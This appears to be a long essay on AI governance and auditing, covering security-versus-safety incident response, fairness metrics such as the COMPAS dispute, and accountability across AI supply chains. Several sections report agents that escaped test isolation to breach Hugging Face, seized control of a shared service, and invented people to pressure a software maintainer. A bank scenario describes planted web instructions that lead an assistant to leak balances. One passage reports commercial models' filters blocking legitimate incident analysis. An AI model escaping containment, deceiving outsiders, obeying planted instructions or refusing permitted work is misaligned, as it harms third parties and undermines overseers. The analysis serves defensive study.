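Security and safety staff also disagree about when to install a patch. Security staff want to install it immediately because attackers may already be using the weakness it fixes. Safety staff want to test the patched system first because people depend on it and the patch may have changed something else.

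Safety measures can obstruct security staff. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Deepwatch, a security company, reports that Hugging Face's staff submitted records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safety filters repeatedly blocked the requests. The staff had to switch to open models that they ran themselves.

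Engineers in other industries have methods for handling such conflicts. Singhal cites a proposal by William Young and Nancy Leveson that starts by identifying unacceptable losses, then works down to the controls that prevent them. The bank could follow the same order for its assistant.

### A Saturday night at the bank

Suppose a researcher tells the bank at 10 pm on a Saturday that a shop's website contains hidden instructions for the assistant, and the logs confirm that the assistant has passed on three customers' balances. The security team wants to switch the assistant off. But about 60 customers use it to block stolen cards on a typical Saturday night, and the telephone line can handle only 40 of them. If a stolen card that stays active until morning costs its owner €300 on average, a shutdown would cost the other 20 customers about €6,000 in total. Leaving the assistant on would risk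 exposing the balance of anyone who asks about a payment.

The bank has already agreed on two losses it won't accept: a stranger learning a customer's balance, and a customer being unable to block a stolen card. Leaving every function on risks exposing balances, but switching them all off would stop customers from blocking stolen cards. The incident lead therefore turns off web browsing and balance enquiries but keeps card blocking on. This works only if engineers gave each function its own switch, which an auditor can check without waiting for an incident.

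At midnight, the language-model company offers a new filter against planted instructions. The security team wants it installed at once, but the safety team fears it will refuse messages that mention theft. Staff try it on 200 realistic requests to block a stolen card. If it refuses none, the bank can be 95% confident it would refuse fewer than about 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, of such requests. That is at most about one of the 60 customers on a typical Saturday, and the telephone line could help that person. The bank installs the filter but leaves browsing off until Monday, when staff can test the filter properly against attacks.

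The three affected customers hear that night what the assistant disclosed. Everyone else sees a notice that it can't answer questions about payments for now. The language-model company gets the full details in confidence, since other banks may use the same model, and the bank publishes a general description after the repair. (Each party's legal duties may require further notices.)

All of this depends on someone having the authority to decide at 10 pm. A security team that can switch the assistant off but doesn't know who can approve a partial service will probably switch everything off, and if nobody is sure who may switch the assistant off, it will probably stay on.

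### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wanted to measure how well two models could find and exploit software weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

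The agents got round the isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for material to help them complete their test tasks, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company handled the attack as a break-in, hiring forensic specialists and reporting it to law enforcement. It made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

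Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the earlier warning signs, and OpenAI's report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared service, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

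On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it over two days and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the route they used to attack Hugging Face relied on a separate, previously unknown weakness.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found but, in effect, did too little revalidation. The same models went back to work a day later, still inclined to look for ways out. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also concludes that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and plans to specify which teams must respond and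 who may pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident later that month. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected.

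In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

These agents used internet access that AISI had given them to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive outsiders. Singhal's distinction fits this case better than it fits the frontier frameworks. The agent stayed within the network limits AISI had set, yet it exposed the project's maintainers and users to a risk they had never agreed to.

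The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some tasks were misconfigured so that they appeared impossible to solve within the rules, but this can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it sometimes occurred even when agents had everything they needed.

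AISI treated containment and the model's behaviour as separate problems. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. To study the behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Better isolation would therefore protect outsiders without correcting the model's behaviour.

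Anthropic's explanation of such failures seems to have changed. On 30 July, it disclosed three other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests run by an outside firm. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Anthropic initially called these closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as people intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed those incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

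Both accounts are more credible because AISI wrote at length about its test design and Anthropic about its model, although each had some incentive to blame the other. Anthropic admits that its security drive that spring, which involved about 150 product engineers, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run in real time. An independent review by the evaluation group METR is also planned.

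The accounts of the two incidents suggest this division of duties:

| | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties | Isolate the tests, limit shared credentials and detect intrusions | Restrict internet access and watch the traffic during each run |
| Safety duties | Train models not to cause harm to complete a task, and check for this in research models too | Anthropic trains the model to respect limits, and AISI sets solvable tasks with clear limits |
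| Duties that fell between teams or organisations | Recognise the agents' messages as a warning, decide whether to stop the test in June, and approve the restart in July | Reconsider internet access as models improve, and agree who monitors a model without its usual safeguards |

The bottom row is evidence that serious problems arise at interfaces, but the other rows matter too. A security team could have limited shared credentials or built live monitoring on its own. The unknown weakness in OpenAI's shared service would have been dangerous even if every team had known its duties.

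### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes within weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that should reinforce one another. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

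In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this standard as an aspiration.

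OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings the changes together. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model passes through three stages: research, use by employees and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Research models train without live internet access, and to find weaknesses in the test environments, OpenAI has teams of models try to break out of them. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work.

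A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI chose shutdown over availability, which is sensible when a stoppage mainly delays researchers. The bank couldn't apply the same rule to card blocking without leaving customers unprotected.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI acts on these rules. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Gomez and colleagues advise auditors to look for documented cases like these. But in the September incident, isolation failed again after OpenAI had strengthened it, and the company doesn't claim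 that its environments can't be breached. EconoTimes also reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments.

OpenAI still decides largely internally whether to make an incident public. Employees can propose disclosure, and any disagreement goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who also recommend safeguards. An auditor could test the whole process with an unannounced weekend drill, recording who answers the alert, whether they pause the work within 30 minutes and who contacts the outside company. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a week after the intrusion had ended.

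## Turning ethical principles into criteria an auditor can test

An auditor can test whether OpenAI's staff pause a suspicious training run within 30 minutes, because the rule specifies an action and a time limit. Ethical principles rarely specify either. AstraZeneca promised that its AI would be fair, then wrote a compliance document to make the promise more concrete. According to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, the company commits in that document to treating people "fairly and equitably" and says it will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor would struggle to prove that the company had not tried to use such datasets.

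More precise wording brings a different difficulty, because people can define "fair" precisely in contradictory ways. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how Facebook delivered job advertisements in France. The advertisements did not target either sex, but Facebook's algorithm showed those for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that the algorithm simply looks for the people most interested. France's equalities regulator found the result discriminatory. An auditor whose only criterion was "advertising must be fair" could have agreed with either Meta or the regulator.

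### From principle to evidence

Before anyone can test the bank's credit model for fairness, someone has to turn the principle into a rule, choose a measure, set a threshold and decide what counts as evidence. Each step involves a value judgement that data alone can't settle.

| Step | What the bank might write | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | We lend fairly | Fairness matters enough to limit profit |
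| Rule | The model must not turn away reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another | Which groups to protect, and from what |
| Measure | Among borrowers who repaid, the share whom the model would have refused, by group | Which kind of mistake matters most |
| Threshold | A gap between groups of no more than 4 percentage points | How much inequality is tolerable |
| Evidence | The model's results on the past three years' borrowers | Who bears the doubt when the data is incomplete or the result unclear |

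Many researchers borrow their threshold from the four-fifths rule in American employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the bank approves 95% of one group and 80% of another. The lower rate is 84% of the higher one, so the bank passes. But it refuses the second group at four times the rate of the first, 20% compared with 5%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can determine whether a test detects discrimination.

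The bank's evidence is also incomplete, because it knows which borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. If it used to be too strict with one group, the few members it accepted may be unusually reliable, and testing them would provide little evidence about those it refused. The bank could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, or find out whether people it refused repaid another lender. Random lending costs money and may leave people with debts they can't manage, while asking other lenders means collecting more personal data.

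Even with good data, a test can be inconclusive. In the experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an automated auditor rarely reached a wrong verdict, but it often reached no verdict when the gap between groups was close to the threshold. Suppose the bank's test finds a gap of 3 points with a margin of error of 2, so the true gap could plausibly be between 1 and 5 points. With a threshold of 4 points, the bank passes if the auditor has to show that the gap exceeds the threshold, but fails if the bank has to show that it doesn't. According to Napolitano, a draft European standard on bias requires evidence that a system is acceptable rather than presuming that it is. That seems right, since the developer is usually the one who can collect more data.

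### Why one model can't satisfy every measure

The choice of measure causes the most trouble, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an identity that connects four numbers. Suppose the bank runs its credit model on past borrowers, and the model flags those it expects to default. For any group of borrowers:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who defaulted.
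- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the model did not flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of borrowers who repaid whom the model flagged anyway.

In a group of N borrowers, pN defaulted, and the model correctly flagged (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N borrowers who repaid gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

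FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works, so the identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a loan officer's. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), and the group with the higher default rate must have the higher false positive rate. The false positive rates are equal only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

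For example, two groups of 1,000 past borrowers might have default rates of 50% and 30%. Real rates are usually much lower, but large ones make the effect easier to see. In both groups, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulted, and the model flagged them | 350 | 210 |
| Defaulted, and the model missed them | 150 | 90 |
| Repaid | 500 | 700 |
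| Repaid, but the model flagged them | 150 | 90 |
| Repaid, and the model did not flag them | 350 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 ≈ 12.9% |

The bank could truthfully report that 70% of the people it flagged in each group defaulted, and that it missed the same share of defaulters in each. A critic could also truthfully report that borrowers who repaid were more than twice as likely to have been flagged in group A as in group B. Among the borrowers the model would approve, 70% repaid in group A and 87% in group B.

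The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 12.9% and keep its PPV at 0.7, but by the identity the model would then miss 70% of that group's defaulters instead of 30%. If a more accurate model raised PPV to 0.9 in both groups and FNR stayed at 0.3, the false positive rates would fall to 7.8% and 3.3%. The gap would shrink from 17 points to 4.4, although the ratio between the rates wouldn't change.

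### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In the first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported how often COMPAS had misclassified them. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica based its accusation of bias on differences like these.

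Northpointe, the developer, responded by appealing to predictive parity, which is closely related to calibration and requires equal PPV. The same figures largely support its case, since they imply that about 62% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Both sides had calculated correctly. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with roughly equal PPV, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable.

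Engineers have to choose which measure to satisfy. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) tried two ways of equalising the error rates of predictions of reoffending, and both sacrificed calibration. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, in which the risk scores are calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates. This is possible because the two conditions apply to different outputs. But the identity still applies to the decisions, so if the bank did this for two groups with different base rates, refused applicants would have a different risk of default in each group.

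Unequal error rates can still be unfair, because the identity takes the base rate as given, and the base rate may itself reflect unfair treatment. If the bank used to charge one group higher interest, some people in that group may have defaulted because of it. Adjusting the data may not fix the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies.

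Which measure to prefer depends partly on how a mistake affects someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further checks, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a score that a doctor reads, it favours calibration. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. It also notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so anyone who demands equal rates by race has to decide whether to demand them by sex too.

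The false positive rate is a defensible main measure for the bank, because a false positive means the bank denies a loan to a reliable borrower. But it should also publish the other rates, since a loan that someone can't repay does harm too.

### Asking questions or applying rules

Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, propose that auditors assess whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with ethical principles, even where the law requires nothing. They regard the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness as fundamentally political. The auditor therefore leaves that choice to the organisation and makes sure that "the right questions have been asked" and that the organisation's resolution is at least "publicly defensible".

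Such an auditor would ask the bank why it chose the false positive rate, who would be better off under another measure, and whether the head of lending would be willing to explain the choice to a refused applicant. AstraZeneca's auditors worked in much the same way. The audit was most fruitful when they and the company's experts discussed different ways to measure a model's properties.

But customers can't easily compare two companies that have each had a thoughtful discussion, and a company with articulate managers may do better in the audit than one with a fairer model. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that these audits are vulnerable to adversarial behaviour and may reinforce existing power structures.

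ForHumanity, a charity that drafts rules for AI audits, wants auditors to have much less discretion. Its *Independent Audit of AI Systems* requires criteria with a yes-or-no answer and doesn't allow an auditor to certify partial compliance. Its *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* adds that auditors should apply rules written by a third party, so that every company receives the same assurance for the same compliance.

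Its cautionary example is Enron, the American energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. In 2000, the auditor Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it was partly checking its own advice. An ethics-based auditor who helps the bank settle on a fairness measure and later audits the result would have a similar but milder conflict of interest.

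The two approaches are more similar than they seem, because ForHumanity's rules come in three strengths. A company must comply with a "SHALL" rule. It can depart from a "SHOULD" rule if it documents the risk it is accepting and why it is tolerable. Under a "MAY" rule, it can choose freely but must record the choice with its pros and cons. Under "SHOULD" and "MAY" rules, the bank therefore makes the choice, and an auditor can give a yes-or-no answer to whether it recorded its reasons.

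Someone still has to judge whether those reasons are good. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which includes draft criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools, auditors work from set criteria but also assess the company's justifications. For example, they would ask whether interviews or job offers better measure a candidate's success.

A fixed rule works best where the law has settled the answer, or where a company could otherwise choose the measure that makes it look best. Whoever writes the rule then makes the value judgement. ForHumanity would accept criteria that a government has approved or that the market has commonly adopted. Government approval gives a rule some democratic authority, but the fact that most banks use a fairness measure doesn't make it fair.

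### Who should write the rules

In the EU, much of this writing falls to CEN and CENELEC, private standards bodies that draft technical standards for the AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* reports the argument of Michael Veale, an academic who works on digital rights, that standards bodies should refuse any mandate to settle social or political issues. He accepts that they could standardise some procedures and technical matters, but expects "a crisis of legitimacy" if legislators pass society's disputes to them.

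*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which Veale co-wrote, explains why the process lacks legitimacy. Consumer organisations rarely have the resources to take part, most people affected by AI have no experience of standardisation, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

The paper also notes that even technical safety standards involve choices about acceptable risk. This weakens the case for refusal, because a body that avoided every value judgement could hardly write safety standards, even for products such as trampolines. If standards bodies do refuse, the decision may pass to each company. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe the resulting dilemma, in which standards bodies can either settle the questions themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus among interested parties that may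 be impossible to reach.

The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, mostly leaves the choice to the developer. Napolitano reports that the developer must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The developer records all this in a "bias profile". This is close to what Veale thought could be standardised, since it prescribes a procedure and leaves the political choice open. But the developer then makes that choice, and because only the authorities see the profile, a refused applicant doesn't know the threshold exists and can't challenge it.

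Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that works in the Netherlands, thinks affected people should help to decide. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, it describes setting up independent commissions to advise on real cases, with members who include people subject to the algorithm, developers and representatives of civil society. In advice on risk profiling, it ruled out using a person's type of SIM card or postcode, because these can stand in for ethnicity. It publishes the advice so that others can reuse or challenge it, and wants standards to require such commissions whenever anyone assesses an AI system for bias.

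Panels can supply knowledge that engineers lack, and publishing their advice gives critics something specific to challenge. The interview doesn't cover how often organisations followed that advice. Panel members are also unelected, and whoever selects them influences the advice. Panels therefore seem better suited to choosing between lawful options, such as two fairness measures for a credit model, than to deciding which groups the law should protect, which is a legislature's job.

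Participation in the European standards has widened somewhat. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation proposed additions to the bias standard during a five-week consultation. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has agreed to contribute its expertise. But the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the Ombudsman still had concerns about the process in late November. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, suggests that the European Commission could write "common specifications" for questions of rights that the standards don't address. A public institution would then at least be answerable for them.

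### A record of the trade-off

Organisations will still have to settle some conflicts between properties themselves, whoever writes the rules. The auditor can use accountability to examine the ethics of these decisions. Even if she can't say which option is right, she can require evidence that an identifiable person made the choice for stated reasons. Such evidence is often missing. Computer Weekly reports that Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who directs the auditing firm Eticas, told a conference in Barcelona that people don't document why they do things, so an auditor sees only the finished model.

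A useful record lists the options considered, the evidence, the person who decided, the people consulted and the date of review. The example below uses invented figures for a conflict in the bank's credit model. Adding noise during training protects past borrowers' privacy, but it can make the model less accurate for minority applicants.

| Entry | The bank's record |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to add privacy noise when retraining the credit model |
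| Options | (a) No noise. (b) Strong protection, ε = 1. (c) Weaker protection, ε = 3, with 4,000 more records from minority borrowers |
| Evidence on privacy | A membership attack was right 62% of the time under (a), 51% under (b) and 55% under (c). Guessing would be right 50% of the time |
| Evidence on fairness | Among borrowers who repaid, the model wrongly flagged 8% of the majority and 9% of the minority under (a), 9% and 16% under (b), and 9% and 11% under (c). The margin of error on each gap is about 1.5 points, and the bank's limit is 4 points |
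| Known weaknesses | The test data contains no refused applicants |
| Choice and reasons | Option (c). Option (b) exceeds the fairness limit, and (a) leaves past borrowers too exposed |
| Who decided | Ana Ribeiro, head of retail lending, on 3 March, before release |
| Who was consulted | The privacy, legal and data-science teams, and a panel of ten applicants, five of whom the bank had refused |
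| Disagreement | The privacy team preferred to delay the release and look for a way to make (b) fairer |
| Review | 3 September, or earlier if the gap exceeds 4 points or an attack is right more than 58% of the time |

The auditor can check most of these entries by rerunning the attack, comparing the date of the decision with the release log, and asking the panel's members whether they saw the figures before giving their views. She should also find out whether Ribeiro had the power to stop the release. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires evidence that the person accountable for bias can influence changes to the product. If the bank publishes a short version of the record, applicants can also challenge the reasoning.

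A complete record can still describe a bad decision. The bank might list two hopeless options beside the one it always wanted, or consult a panel and ignore it. It might also weigh everything honestly and still get it wrong, for instance because its data omits refused applicants and including them would have shown a much larger gap. Careful documentation also does not excuse unlawful discrimination.

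Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warns that without established good practice, a claim that someone has audited a system may create a false sense of security. The auditor of the credit model should therefore report that the bank followed its procedure and stayed within its own limit on one measure of fairness, name that measure, and avoid calling the model fair.

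## Who is answerable when several parties share a system

The bank's decision record names Ana Ribeiro as the person who chose how much privacy noise to add to the credit model. Control of the customer assistant, however, is split among three companies. The language-model company can change the model, the cloud firm runs the servers, and the bank decides what the assistant may do with customers' accounts. If the assistant tells a customer that it has blocked her stolen card and the card still works, each company can plausibly blame another.

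When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. This is called the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her remark that after a mishap "it may not be obvious who is to blame". In a software company, no one person makes all the decisions, separate groups of engineers build separate parts, and those parts often depend on other companies' software.

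Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that it has become harder to determine who is answerable. A software company used to combine other firms' components into one product. Now each supplier often keeps running its own component and sells access to it over the internet. For example, universities have bought exam-monitoring software that relies on Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly for some students, every university using the software inherits the fault, and none can inspect Amazon's model.

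Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences, such as a regulator. This depends on knowing who did what, but companies can rarely see far along their supply chains. A company knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this view the accountability horizon. This limit undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a system was built and how people use it. The supplier knows the first and the customer knows the second, so often nobody knows enough about both.

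In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these links from public documents. They started with 36 model developers, searched the web month by month, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear. It leaves out private deals and is most complete around large developers. An auditor could use it to find a supplier's known partners, but a missing link does not prove that two organisations have no relationship.

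### What should pass at each handover

Whoever takes on a duty needs the information to foresee harm and the control to prevent it. The table applies this to the assistant's supply chain. The bank connects the model to its own account systems, so it is both the integrator and the deployer. Many companies instead buy a finished assistant from a separate integrator.

| Handover | Information | Control | Duty | What often gets lost |
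|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier to model developer | Where the data came from, permissions and known gaps | The means to remove or correct records | Check that the data suits the model | Who collected and labelled the data |
| Model developer to integrator | Test results, known weaknesses and notice of changes | The option to keep using a tested version | Test the model for its new purpose | Warning of an update, and the developer's hidden instructions |
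| Integrator to cloud host | Which data is sensitive and how long to keep it | Access to the servers, within agreed limits | Protect the data, report intrusions and supply logs | Notice that the host has changed what it records |
| Integrator to deployer | Intended uses, and when to distrust the output | A switch for each function | Supervise the system and report faults | The reasons behind the limits on use |
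| Deployer to user | That this is an AI system, and what it can't do | A way to reach a person | Very little, because the deployer still answers for the service | The user's complaint, which may never reach the model developer |

Suppliers in this chain tend to pass on duties more readily than control. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard contracts in which suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service but disclaim liability for the consequences of its use. Data protection law can produce a similar mismatch. It usually treats the customer as the "controller", who is mainly responsible, and the AI supplier as a "processor" acting on the customer's instructions, even though the supplier decides most of how the service works. The EU's Court of Justice gives more weight to who actually controls the processing than to the contract, but establishing who does takes a lawsuit or a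 regulator's investigation.

Companies that share a system can also change the model's behaviour without each other's knowledge. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Each company in the chain can add its own, and the rest often can't see them. If the language-model company tells the model to keep its answers short and the bank tells it to mention every fee, the assistant might leave out a fee even though neither instruction is faulty on its own. The paper raises the question of whether a company should answer only for its own instructions or also for how they combine with others.

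*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation using the system. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know it created one, or may have supplied a part that becomes risky only in combination with others. A better contract can address confidentiality, but the other two problems require joint testing. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the user's share. If the language-model company changed the model without notice and the bank never tested card blocking, both would be answerable for the stolen card.

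### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, meaning the developer, and fewer on the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign supervision to people with the competence and authority to do it. The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and suspend it if normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

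Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so an auditor may find the evidence in files that don't mention AI. Other deployers may have no evidence. An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many deployers read the provider's duties and conclude that compliance is the provider's job.

A deployer can also become a provider. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if it does any of the following:

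- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The bank could change a system's purpose without writing any code, for example if its loan officers start asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. Credit scoring is high-risk, so if the bank adopts this practice, it takes on a provider's duties for a system it didn't build.

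Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for this kind of transfer. They argued that the new provider would be unable to meet requirements about training and testing and might pretend that it could, while the company that controlled the technology would have no obligations. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring the original provider to cooperate. Since the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, Article 25 has specified that cooperation includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

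The original provider can avoid these duties to help by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms of use include this statement and the loan officers ignore it, the bank has a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the supplier's help. An auditor should therefore compare the supplier's terms with what staff actually do.

It can be hard to tell when a modification is substantial. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings counts, since this changes who gets an interview but not the code. Much depends on which changes the vendor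 anticipated in the original conformity assessment, so a vendor that assesses a wide range of changes in advance leaves its customers less work.

### Where general-purpose models strain the division

A general-purpose chatbot has no such assessment to compare a change with, because nobody assessed it for one intended purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a chatbot for all its staff. Employees in human resources use it to summarise CVs, and some begin using it to compare candidates. If this is enough to make the company a provider, many ordinary users of chatbots will become providers too. If it isn't, a company could let a chatbot influence its hiring while avoiding the rules for hiring software.

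AI agents make responsibility even harder to divide. An agent with access to a company's systems might contribute to a high-risk decision that nobody assigned to it. Article 25 refers to someone who modifies the intended purpose, but such a person is hard to identify in this case. Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to this situation and asks for further guidance.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a part to agree in writing on the information, access and help the supplier will give. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. In a companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), Schnurr points out a practical difficulty: a provider may not know who all its suppliers are. A supplier may also be unaware of the relationship, for instance when an agent calls its web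 service in the middle of a task.

Schnurr compares two ways to get the information to the provider of the high-risk system. Each supplier could report to the provider directly, or each company could ask its own supplier and pass the answer along. Schnurr recommends passing it along because this relies on contracts that already exist. But Article 25(4) hardly addresses what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, and one uncooperative company can keep the information from reaching anyone further down.

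Schnurr would also limit the article's duties to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would protect small web services from unexpected obligations, but it would also suit large technology companies. The think tank that published both papers received support or input for the series from Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, though it says they are not responsible for the content.

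### The three lines inside an organisation

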